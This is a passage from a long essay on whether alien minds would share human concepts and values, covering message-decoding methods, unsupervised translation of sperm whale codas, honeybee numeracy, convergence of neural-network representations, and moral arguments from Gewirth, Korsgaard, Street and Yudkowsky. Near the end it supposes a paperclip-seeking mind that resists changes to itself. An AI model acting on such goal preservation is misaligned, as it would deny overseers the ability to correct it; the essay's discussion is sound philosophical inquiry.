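Perhaps a computer could take some of these steps without relying on human habits. Reddick solved a real message made of pictures just by changing the width of the window on her screen until the pictures appeared. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) automate this search in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, using compressibility instead of a human eye.

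Suppose the message is 010010010010. In rows of three, it becomes 010, 010, 010, 010, and the 1s form a vertical line. In rows of four, it becomes 0100, 1001, 0010, which is harder to describe. The correct width usually gives the simplest arrangement, because neighbouring parts of a picture tend to be alike.

For each possible width, Zenil and colleagues divide the resulting picture into squares of 4 × 4 dots, estimate the complexity of each square, and add up the estimates. The estimates come from a table they made by running many small Turing machines and recording how often each pattern appeared. For the Arecibo message, the total drops sharply at a width of 23, the correct width. The choice of machines could affect the table, as it affects Solomonoff's prior. But a measure that doesn't use the table also singled out widths close to 23, so the choice probably matters little here.

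The method usually worked on other pictures too. In a set of six varied images, the correct width was always among the best three candidates, and it came first for four of the images. In a test with 102 photographs, the correct dimensions had the lowest complexity about 80% of the time. Noise is a problem for small pictures. The method still found the Arecibo picture's width after the researchers replaced 3% of the dots at random, but failed when they replaced more.

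*Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) presents another such score. The score marked the Arecibo signal as likely to contain something a human could read and identified the picture's correct proportions, without any information about what familiar objects look like.

These methods need less from the reader than Heller's puzzle did, but they still assume the senders laid out their message in a grid and left some repetition in it. Garrett (2026) points out in *Beyond the Beacon* that a well-compressed or encrypted message may look just like noise. An alien species without eyes might also have no reason to send pictures.

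After finding the width, a recipient still has to work out what the pictures show, which is most of the task. The Arecibo message contains rough drawings of a human, a DNA molecule and the telescope. Zenil and colleagues say that these depend almost completely on human conventions for making and reading pictures. A program can arrange the dots in 23 columns without identifying one group of them as a person.

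### From a picture to its meaning

The art project A Sign in Space separated these two tasks more clearly than its predecessors. In May 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth a simulated alien message that the artist Daniela de Paulis had composed with a small group of scientists. According to the European Space Agency, an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. It contained what looked like a map of stars. A year later, Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, found the picture hidden in the message.

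The SETI Institute, a research organisation that took part, published the father's explanation. He treated the 625 points of the map as the start of a moving pattern. A rule divides the grid into squares of 2 × 2 cells and, wherever a square contains exactly one point, moves that point a quarter turn anticlockwise. After 6,625 steps the points form diagrams of five amino acids, the molecules that make up proteins. The diagrams last for a single step, about a tenth of a second in his simulation.

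The Chaffins had to recognise when to stop, and they could because human chemists draw molecules this way. Readers who used other diagrams might have watched the same pattern and seen nothing special at step 6,625. The father described the notation as "universal (hopefully)".

The project's designers confirmed that the amino acids were the picture they had intended. But AccuWeather's *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* reported that the community could not agree on what the amino acids represented. They might be a greeting, a description of the senders' bodies or a recipe. Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* says that De Paulis wanted to encourage several interpretations, and the designers have deliberately left the question open, so we shouldn't count the disagreement as a failure by the readers. The case shows that people can agree completely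 about what is in a picture and still not know what the sender meant by it.

Artificial intelligence might make decoding faster, but it could also hide this problem. Garrett notes that machine learning is already good at detecting structure in unfamiliar radio signals. Interpreting the content is a different task. A system trained only on human languages, mathematics and images may produce a fluent, consistent translation that reflects its training more than the signal, and its users could easily mistake this for a successful decoding.

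In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) measured how often such mistakes go unnoticed. They invented a language for a world of 32 scenes. Each scene contains one to four triangles or circles, which are either red or blue and either moving fast or still. The language has no word for shape. Its word ZUMU means "red and fast", and other words indicate whether the number of objects is even or odd. A program tried to learn the language by requesting scenes and seeing which words a simulated speaker used for them.

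When the program tested its guesses on randomly chosen scenes, 12 of 50 runs ended with it having accepted at least one wrong translation. In one run of a variant of this method, it decided that ZUMU meant "red triangle". The program could instead choose scenes on which its remaining guesses disagreed, such as a fast red circle, which fits "red and fast" but not "red triangle". When it did this and gave unresolved words a second round of tests, none of the 50 runs ended with such a mistake.

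The program had an advantage over any reader of a real alien message, because Cordella and Cappelli had given it a list of possible meanings that included the right ones. They also tested it on two words whose meanings were not on the list, including one whose meaning depended on earlier scenes. The program learned neither word until a language model or a person suggested new meanings for it to test.

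It could also ask for the scenes it needed, which the reader of a one-way message can't do. The senders have to guess which misreadings are likely and include an example that rules out each one, as Freudenthal did for POF and RIK. He noticed that problem because a human reader could make the same mistake, but he had no similar way to find mistakes that only an alien would make.

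## Do differently built minds form the same concepts?

Only humans read the test messages, but researchers can also study animals whose brains evolved largely apart from ours, and artificial neural networks, which did not evolve at all. If systems this different form the same concepts as we do, an alien might too.

### Honeybees and number

Humans and honeybees last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and a bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons. Bees are therefore a good test of Minsky's view that all evolving minds discover arithmetic.

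In the 1990s, Chittka and Geiger trained bees to find food after flying past a row of landmarks, then changed the number of landmarks on the route. Some bees searched after the usual number of landmarks instead of at the usual distance. *Counting insects* describes a later field study that tracked individual bees by radar. Most relied on distance, but a clear minority searched near the landmark that came at the right point in the sequence. In the laboratory, bees learned rules such as "search after the third landmark" and applied them to landmarks that looked different, but they failed with numbers above four.

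In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees saw a pattern of two or three shapes at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and had to choose the arm that showed the same number of shapes. They could then tell three from four without more training, but not four from five or six.

Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, explain how they taught bees to add and subtract one in a maze. If the shapes at the entrance were blue, the arm with one more shape held sugar water, and if they were yellow, the arm with one fewer did. The wrong arm held bitter quinine. After 100 training trials, they tested the bees with three shapes at the entrance, a number they had not used there in training. The bees chose correctly in 60–75% of test trials, where guessing would give 50%.

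Bees that have learned to pick the smaller of two numbers also treat an empty display as smaller than a display of one or two items. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports a similar result for a network that had learned only to recognise objects. Some of its units responded to empty displays as a quantity.

Bees may not be using number in all these tasks. A picture with more shapes usually also has more edges and finer detail. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues found that bees solved a typical task with cues of this kind. A simple model of bee vision with no numerical processing also reproduced behaviour that other researchers had taken as evidence that bees use number. This objection is weaker for landmark tasks, because a bee passes landmarks one at a time.

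Even if bees use number, they have much less than arithmetic. Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013), in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, found the same limit of four across experiments with very different methods. By contrast, Minsky's counting machines can always add one more, and Euclid's theorem about primes makes no sense without numbers that go on forever. The bee experiments support the claim that very different brains can pick out small quantities, but they also show what bees can learn when a human chooses the rule and rewards it, which may not be what bees use in a meadow.

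### The structure of sperm whale calls

Researchers studying sperm whales can examine a communication system that humans did not design. Our last common ancestor with them lived about 90 million years ago (Kemeny, 2026, *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*). The whales exchange groups of clicks called codas, most of which last less than two seconds. Biologists had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types.

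Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 of this clan's codas and found that the types are built from simpler features. Each coda has one of 18 rhythms (the relative spacing of its clicks) and one of five tempos (its overall length). Whales also gradually lengthen or shorten successive codas ("rubato") and sometimes add an extra click (an "ornament"). At least 143 combinations of these features occur frequently, so a coda could carry up to twice as much information as it could with only 21 fixed types.

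The clicks also differ in sound. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, found that some codas have one strong resonance below 10,000 hertz, at about 5,800, while others have two, at about 3,800 and 6,600. They call the two kinds "a" and "i" by analogy with human vowels. In about 78% of codas, all the clicks were the same kind, which would be surprising if the difference were random. A follow-up, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), found that a-codas generally last longer and i-codas come in a short and a long form. When the first or last click doesn't match its own coda, it often matches the neighbouring coda, much as sounds blend together in human speech.

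Some marine biologists reject the comparison with vowels. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell calls it "completely nonsense" and suspects the recordings themselves produced the pattern. Stephanie King thinks the pattern may reflect how alert the whales are. Beguš replies that his team found the same pattern in recordings other laboratories made with different equipment.

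Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, retested the claims about timing with the original data. The evidence for rubato passed every test, but the claim that whales take turns held up less well. In 13.6% of successive pairs of codas, one whale answered within two seconds of the end of the other's coda. Shuffling each whale's own pauses raised that figure to 23.4%. The whales otherwise overlapped, which they did more often than chance would predict, or waited longer. Whales also tend to have similar tempos at the same time, but so did simulated whales that had no influence on one another.

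None of this shows what a coda means. *Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) compared 1,952 codas with violin music by Bach, drumming and singing. A program was 16 percentage points better at predicting the sound of a whole coda when it was given information about which click sounds the coda contained, as well as their timing. The gain was 9 points for drumming and nothing for Bach. The comparison is a useful warning, because a violin piece can have an elaborate structure without stating anything.

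To learn what codas mean, researchers have to connect them with something outside the codas themselves. Biologists know that some codas signal which clan a whale belongs to. Margherita Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reports that whales shorten the gaps between clicks and favour one pattern when vessels are around. The whales might be communicating about the ships, but the change might equally be a sign of stress or a way to be heard over the engines.

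### Translating with no known meanings

If whales do say things, a computer might be able to translate them from recordings alone. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) work out when this is possible. Their translator has no sentences with known meanings and can't ask the whales for examples. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, it also can't watch what they are doing.

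The method starts with a collection of recorded texts and a set of candidate translators, each of which turns every whale text into an English one. It also needs a prior ρ, which gives each English text a probability of being something a whale might say. Ordinary English would be a poor guide, since whales don't discuss smartphones, but a language model that has been told about whales' lives might provide a better one. The method gives each translator f a score:

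score(f) = ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × ... × ρ(f(x_m))

Here x₁ to x_m are the recorded texts. The translator with the highest score wins.

Suppose a translator wrongly renders the whales' word for "reef" as "ocean basin". The sentence "I just returned from the ocean basin" sounds fine, but the whale then mentions all the sea turtles there, and turtles don't live at the bottom of an ocean basin. GPT-3, an early language model, gave a passage with turtles at a reef about a thousand times the probability of a similar passage that put them in the basin. Over many texts, a wrong translator should produce more and more implausible sentences.

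### Why a richer language can be easier

Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise in a model they call common nonsense. They assume that each English text has some chance α of being nonsense that the whales would not say and the prior rules out, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If α is 1/10 and a translator gets 100 texts wrong, the chance that none of its mistakes is nonsense is roughly 0.9^100, or 1 in 38,000.

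There may be so many wrong translators that some could survive by luck. If each translator can be described in 1,000 bits, there are at most 2^1000 of them. The expected number that get k texts wrong without ever producing nonsense is at most about 2^1000 × 0.9^k, which falls below 1 when k reaches about 6,600. So once we have seen every text, any remaining translator probably gets fewer than 6,600 wrong, however large the language. That could be 66% of the texts in a language with 10,000, but it is less than 1% in a language with a million.

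The theorem also allows for having only m recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of texts that the winning translator gets wrong satisfies:

error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/T) × ln(6N/δ)

T is the number of texts in the language before the nonsense is removed, and N is the number of candidate translators. With α = 1/10, 1,000-bit translators and δ = 1%, about 840,000 recordings are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5%, if the language has at least 13 million texts. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues had 8,719 codas. Fewer recordings might be enough, because the proof uses generous constants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some cases no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The amount of data needed grows with the translator's length in much the same way as it would if every recording came with its correct translation.

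A richer language helps only if the translator grows more slowly than the language, which is likely if sentences are built from reusable parts. In another of their models, every sentence states that one animal eats another. Ten animals give 100 possible sentences but only 10 names to translate, and 100 animals give 10,000 sentences but only 100 names.

In their example, a reader who knows no Welsh sees the sentences "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and knows from English texts that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, so it should be the shark. Then "eog" must be salmon and "bennog" herring.

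The two sides need not agree on every fact. But even with unlimited recordings, the bound on the error contains a term proportional to 1/(α²d), where α is now the degree of agreement and d is the average number of facts about each animal. If agreement halves, the average number of facts per animal must quadruple to keep this term the same.

These results concern how much information the recordings contain, and finding the best translator might still take far too long. The theory also assumes that one of the candidate translators is correct and that the prior gives some probability to what the whales really say. A remark about sonar might be translated only as "(something about echolocation)". The prior favours translations that make sense to us, much as Davidson's principle of charity does, so fluent English from this method would not be independent evidence that whales share our concepts.

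Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose testing a translator by having it translate a conversation one turn at a time, then checking whether the result makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. A program that invents a plausible sentence for each turn should fail, because its sentences are unrelated and would make as much sense in any order. But a translator that consistently swapped "left" with "right" could pass.

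### Neural networks that arrange things alike

Researchers can look inside artificial neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, they come to treat the same things as similar, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They think networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

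Researchers can measure agreement between two networks by comparing neighbours. Suppose a vision network turns each of 1,000 photographs into a list of numbers, and a language network does the same for their captions. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, we find the ten other photographs with the closest lists, then do the same for its caption. If three of the ten captions belong to photographs among the first ten, the dog's score is 0.3. The average score over all 1,000 pairs would be about 0.01 for unrelated networks and 1 for perfect agreement.

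The scores rose as the networks became larger and more capable, but the highest score between a vision network and a language network was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They explain the rise partly by arguing that fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few. This argument is close to Minsky's sparseness principle, applied to whole systems of concepts.

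### Translating between networks without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of the idea in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Two networks that read text may give the same sentence completely different lists. Jha and colleagues trained a program called vec2vec to convert one network's lists into the other's, without ever showing it both networks' lists for the same sentence. The program learns to produce lists that look typical of the second network and that it can convert back into the originals.

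They then checked whether each converted list was closest to the right text among about 8,000. For one pair of networks, it was in 99% of cases, and the right text's average rank was 1.19. Without conversion, the average rank was 4,169, no better than chance. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later found that a linear conversion is enough, in which each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one.

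This is impressive evidence that the two networks organise text in nearly the same way. It also shows that translation without paired examples can work in practice when two systems share enough structure. But both networks learned from human-written text, so the result is weaker evidence that a human and an alien would form the same concepts.

### How much of the agreement is real

Larger networks can score higher on similarity by luck because they have more layers to compare. Each layer has its own representation, and researchers often report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain score by accident, the best pair would reach it 13% of the time for the small networks and 90% for the large ones.

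Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by comparing the real scores with those produced by chance. Agreement about close neighbours still increased with network size, but the increase largely disappeared on a measure that compares the whole arrangement. They concluded that networks converge only on which things are near each other, and named this view after Aristotle.

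Two papers from autumn 2026 dispute this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement about how items are related remains after correction, both among close neighbours and across the whole arrangement. The trend weakened as the test required closer agreement about exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that Gröger and colleagues' negative result could come from how they corrected for choosing the best pair of layers. It is therefore still an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

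*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even when two networks' representations correlate, the correlation doesn't settle what either network represents. If a unit responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Quine's linguist similarly couldn't tell whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". The paper recommends looking at how a network uses its representations in tasks.

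### What would count as evidence about aliens

Bees and whales did not learn from human records, but they inherited cells, genes and perhaps some ways of processing information from ancestors they share with us. They also live among the same kinds of objects. A bee's ability to distinguish three landmarks from four is good evidence that evolution can produce a sense of small numbers in more than one way on a planet where things come in separate pieces. We can infer little from this about a mind that evolved without solid objects around it.

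Networks have the opposite limitation. They inherited nothing from our ancestors, but they learned from photographs people took and captions people wrote. A photographer who centres a dog in the frame has already decided that the dog is worth noticing. Two networks might agree because both have learned how humans divide up the world, not because there is only one good way to divide it. Vision and language networks agree much less than two text networks do, which fits this explanation, but the scores come from different measures, and pictures and captions also carry different information.

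Researchers have begun to study codes that humans did not write. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), artificial agents invented signals to tell each other which picture they had seen, and a program translated the signals into English without paired examples. The signals were easier to translate when the pictures were more varied, as Goldwasser and colleagues' theory would suggest, though the pictures still came from humans.

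A better experiment would put agents in a simulated world with no human pictures or text, and with objects and laws unlike ours. Different groups of agents would have different senses and learn separately. If their representations still matched after correction for chance, that would be evidence for shared concepts. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could change one agent's representation of an object, make the corresponding change in another, and correctly predict how both would behave. The researchers would still have chosen the world, so they would have to repeat the experiment in many different ones.

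The strongest evidence against shared concepts would be two agents that do equally well at the same wide range of tasks in the same world, but have no simple conversion between their representations, even when plenty of paired examples are available to help find one. If the search had no paired examples, failing to find a conversion would be much weaker evidence, because the search might have missed one that exists.

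For whales, the best test is to play codas back to them, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. If a translation correctly predicted how whales would respond to a sequence they had never heard, and rival translations predicted a different response, that would be evidence for it that doesn't depend on how sensible it sounds in English.

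## Can an argument change what a reasoner wants?

An observation can show that a prediction is wrong, but it can't by itself contradict a goal. Suppose one astronomer predicts that a star will dim tonight and another wants it to dim. If the star stays bright, the first astronomer was wrong. The second is disappointed but has made no mistake, because wanting the star to dim isn't the same as predicting that it will.

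In the usual theory of rational choice, a reasoner picks the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = the sum of P(outcome given the action) × value(outcome) over all possible outcomes

Updating on evidence by Bayes' rule changes a reasoner's probabilities but not its values. Two reasoners who have come to agree on every probability may both be 90% sure that a certain signal will start a war, and one may still send it while the other tries to stop it.

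Many wants depend on beliefs. A traveller who wants to catch the noon train will lose interest in it when she hears that a strike has stopped it. Catching the train was an instrumental goal, which she had only because it would get her home. If she wants to be at home for its own sake, that is a final goal, and it is much harder to see how an argument could give her a new final goal. David Hume famously argued that statements about what is the case don't imply anything about what ought to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example that even if most people in a society want blasphemy to be a crime, it doesn't follow that it should be one. Gewirth, an American philosopher, thought he had found a way round this problem.

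### Gewirth's derivation

Gewirth starts from what an agent must accept simply because it acts. By an agent he means anyone who acts for a purpose and by unforced choice. Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), a course handout, breaks the reasoning into 14 lines. These are the main steps, as an agent might think them through:

1. I am doing X in order to achieve a purpose, E.
2. I therefore regard E as good.
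3. Whatever my purpose, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it, so for me these are goods I can't do without.
4. So I must have both.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have a right to them.
7. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
8. Every agent with purposes has the same right.

"Good" in step 2 means only that the agent considers E worth achieving, so a burglar can call a burglary good. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour. Well-being includes life, health, and whatever an agent needs to keep or extend its abilities, such as safety from theft. A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different equipment, but both need freedom and well-being.

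The first four steps are about what I value and need, whereas step 5 is about what other people should do. Gewirth argues for step 5 by contradiction. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, I accept that other people may take them away. I then also accept that I may go without them, which contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

He defends step 7 in a similar way. Suppose I claim the right only because I am an American. I would have to admit that I would lose it if I stopped being one. But steps 1 to 6 apply to any agent, so I would still have to claim the right then. My claim must therefore rest on my being an agent, and other agents can say the same about themselves.

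If the derivation works, it applies both to us and to aliens who act freely for purposes. It shows only that every rational agent must accept that all agents have these rights, not that they do have them, but that acceptance would be enough for someone trying to persuade a stranger.

### From a need to a right

The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5, where it moves from a need to a right. Notes from the same Pomona College course include the question of whether a person who needs a heart transplant to live is logically committed to thinking she has a right to one. It seems that she isn't, because she can want a heart desperately and still admit that nobody owes her one.

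The contradiction depends on what "must" and "may" mean. Martin Golding objected that the "must" in step 4 expresses a need, while "others may interfere" concerns what morality permits, so the two don't conflict. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, replies that both words express the agent's own requirements for acting. But "others may interfere" then means only that their interference is compatible with my needs. I will certainly deny that, but my denial establishes only that interference would deprive me of something I need, and other people can agree with that and interfere anyway.

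A farmer who needs a dry week for the harvest doesn't think the rain ought to hold off. People, unlike rain, can understand a demand, and Gewirth relies on this difference. But an alien could have urgent needs without thinking that we owed it anything. It might treat us as the farmer treats the weather, as something to predict and guard against.

Golding also described an amoralist who neither claims rights nor denies having them, because she doesn't use the concept. Gewirth answers that she can't avoid the concept. If her life is in danger and only X will save it, Gewirth argues, she must accept "I ought to do X". She must then accept "I ought to be free to do X", and therefore "others ought not to stop me". The first statement is advice to herself, and so is the second if it means only that she needs to be free. The third follows only if her needs give other people a reason to act. Two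 shipwrecked sailors may each think "I ought to grab that plank" without thinking that the other ought to let go.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote a version of Gewirth's argument in a formal language and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step. The program verifies the whole proof in under a second, but they first had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is a necessary good from an agent's point of view, and is possible, then it ought to come about. Another, a stronger form of Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", is that if something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.

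Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call these repairs minor, but the first is a large concession. Its "ought" is impersonal, so it covers other people as well as the agent, and the premise turns a need into an obligation in a single step. The program has established that the conclusion follows from the premises, which an amoralist can accept while rejecting this premise.

### From my right to everyone's

Other critics allow the agent to make its claim but object to generalising it. Bauhn (2024) collects several of these objections in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*. Adina Schwartz argued that an agent can consistently demand freedom and well-being for itself while wanting others to fail. James Sterba thought that generalising a claim based on self-interest yields only the principle that each agent ought to protect its own freedom and well-being, which everyone could follow in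 a war of all against all.

Bauhn replies that these critics overlook what prudence involves. A prudent person knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to protect abilities that serve any purpose. Even if she hopes to climb the Matterhorn, she will claim a right to freedom and well-being rather than to a personal trainer. She comes to think of herself as a "generic agent", and must then recognise that every other agent has the same claim.

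This explains why she should value her own general abilities, but not why she should value other people's. Someone may prefer cash to theatre tickets because cash buys anything, without wanting everybody to have cash. The reply also assumes that purposes change. Bauhn takes this idea of prudence from Aristotle, who was writing about human lives. An alien with one permanent goal would have no reason to prepare for other goals.

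Some careful readers find the derivation compelling. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* is by a philosophy professor who had dismissed Gewirth because of another philosopher's objections, then read Gewirth's book and decided that Gewirth was right. But many professional critics have studied the same steps and rejected them, which is a problem for an argument that every rational agent is supposed to accept.

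### Korsgaard's standards for action

Christine Korsgaard also tries to derive morality from agency, but she starts from what makes something an action. Some things have standards because of what they are. A house is for shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, whatever its builder thinks. Korsgaard holds that actions have such standards too.

Korsgaard argues, roughly, that an action is something I do, unlike a twitch, which happens to me. If I always did whatever my strongest impulse pushed me to do, there would be only a series of impulses and no "I" that acted. To act, I must therefore decide whether an impulse gives me a good reason, using a principle that I would also apply in similar cases. Acting thus commits me to general principles, as Kant thought. Korsgaard adds that reasons are public, so if my needs give me reasons, they can give you reasons too, and yours can give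 me reasons. She concludes that I must respect other people's humanity as well as my own.

The earlier steps are plausible for any mind that plans. An alien that acted on each new impulse would never finish building a radio transmitter. But "exploit anyone weaker whenever it pays" is also a general principle, and a mind could organise its whole life around it. The argument relies on the claim that reasons are public to exclude such principles, and that claim is the hardest part to accept. Korsgaard argues that I already have to share reasons with my future self, but that is easier because my future self will probably have most of my goals.

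### Opting out of agency

David Enoch's objection, which he introduced in *Agency, shmagency* (2006), applies to every argument of this type. In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), he uses the name constitutivism for views that try to base norms on what is constitutive of action and agency.

*New Shmagency Worries* explains the objection to constitutivism with chess. The rules and aims of chess guide a player's moves, but they give nobody a reason to play chess instead of "shmess", a slightly different game. Similarly, a "shmagent" is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature the constitutivist relies on. If Korsgaard tells a shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can reply that it is happy to "shmact" and ask why it should be an agent.

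Constitutivists answer that one can stop playing chess but can't stop acting, because even a decision to stop acting would be an action. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, and intends to be guided by the answer, is already deliberating as agents do.

This reply works if agency means something minimal, such as choosing means to one's ends. A fleet of machines that steers asteroids cannot steer them without doing this. But agency in this sense doesn't include treating other people's reasons as one's own. If we add that to the definition to derive morality from it, the fleet can stop being an agent in the new sense and still steer as skilfully as before. The constitutivist needs a single notion of agency that is inescapable and also implies morality, and nobody has produced one that most philosophers accept.

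*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers another defence, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This may be right about what justifies moral demands, but it does not help persuade a shmagent, who lacks the feature those reasons depend on.

### A coherent Caligula

Sharon Street considers an ideally coherent Caligula, a character she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula values torturing people above everything else. He makes no factual or logical errors, and his values are fully consistent, so no argument can show him to be inconsistent. Street holds that a creature's reasons depend on its own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture.

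Caligula's goals don't conflict with one another, but some people's strange goals do. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he books an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a milder one on another day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street's paper on this man, explains that she considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the booking. We could point out this conflict between his earlier and later selves, and he might have a reason of his own to seek a compromise between them.

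Parfit believed that some reasons don't depend on what anyone wants. On that view, Caligula has a reason to stop but fails to recognise it. Parfit and Street disagree about whether Caligula is making a mistake. Their disagreement doesn't affect whether we can persuade him, because on both views he could hear every argument and carry on.

A mind like this is possible, even though real people who enjoy cruelty usually also care about friends or their reputation, which an argument can appeal to. Nothing in the description of Caligula is contradictory, and a single possible case is enough to refute the claim that reasoning alone leads every mind to morality.

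### Yudkowsky on the principle every mind must reach

In his essay against universally compelling arguments, published on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky warns designers of artificial minds against two hopes. One is that they need to program only a single great moral principle. The other, which he considers worse, is that they needn't program even that, because any artificial mind will inevitably reach it. He says that when he was younger he was among those who held a milder form of the second hope, in which designers leave a mind "perfectly free" so that it can find virtue for itself.

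A commenter replied that a mind cleverer than us might work out which humans are right about ethics. Yudkowsky asked what code the mind would run to make that judgment, and where the code would come from. The commenter answered that if we already knew, the mind wouldn't be cleverer than us. That is a fair answer about discovery, since we don't need to know in advance how someone will prove a theorem. But Caligula could understand ethics better than anyone and use that understanding to choose his victims. Something in the mind must also make it care about what it discovers, and greater cleverness doesn't explain where that would come from.

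### Cooperation without a shared morality

Successful species might still end up with similar norms because other norms fail. *Alien Axiology*, an online essay, argues for this by analogy with eyes, which evolved independently many times because nearly every animal benefits from detecting light. The essay claims that species become more cooperative as they grow more intelligent and spread into more environments. In Cixin Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, growing civilisations fight over a finite galaxy. The essay responds that a species that abuses weaker ones invites stronger ones to abuse it.

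Game theory supports part of this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate with or exploit the other. The table shows one player's typical rewards.

| | The other cooperates | The other exploits |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| I exploit | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, exploiting pays better whatever the other does. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability w of another, and that the other player cooperates until I exploit, then exploits me for ever. My expected totals are:

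always cooperating: 3 / (1 − w)

always exploiting: 5 + w / (1 − w)

If w is 9/10, cooperating earns 30 and exploiting earns 14. If w is 1/10, cooperating earns about 3.3 and exploiting about 5.1. Both earn the same amount when w is 1/2. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* concluded that cooperation would be a "convergent value" for creatures whose whole environment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

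But players who always exploit each other are also in a stable position, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The calculation also assumes that the victim can retaliate, which humans might be unable to do against a much stronger species. *Alien Axiology* relies on a still stronger species to deter the first, but that species would have to find out what happened and care about it. The essay sets aside the species that humans have wiped out because we mostly did so unintentionally, but a stronger species could wipe out a weaker one unintentionally too.

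The essay also argues that a species foolish enough to start a galactic war would lose, just as a chess player rated under 1,000 would lose to one rated over 2,000. Under the usual rating formula, the weaker player would indeed score only about one point in 300 games, but the comparison works only if aggressive species are bad strategists. In one of the essay's own examples, aliens who may be mistaken but are hardly stupid break a treaty and attack because they calculate that humans would one day destroy them.

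A reasoner that always benefits from cooperating may still value cooperation only as a means to its other goals. The coherent Caligula would keep his promises as long as breaking them would leave him with fewer victims later. Selection might also favour creatures that value cooperation for its own sake, since they needn't work out the benefits each time and others may find them easier to trust. That seems a plausible account of human decency, and something similar could happen in other species. Such a species would already value cooperation because of selection, not because an argument had persuaded it.

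### Selection for intelligence and its limits

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, defends a different kind of convergence. It argues that, among minds that compete and improve themselves, selection favours goals that involve becoming more intelligent and keeping options open. This is an argument against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The essay accepts that strange minds are possible, that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that no argument compels every mind.

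The essay's example is a mind that wants only paperclips. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and it must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that doesn't have to do either may overtake it. The essay also cites humans, whose urge to explore the next valley has grown into the scientific study of the whole universe.

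The paperclip mind could do science to serve its goal, however, and remembering what a paperclip is might take very little effort. One commenter pointed out that ants thrive without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing agents might beat intelligent ones. Other critics replied that the thesis is about which minds someone could build, not which ones would win a competition. They also noted that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, so two minds that both wanted this could still want very different universes.

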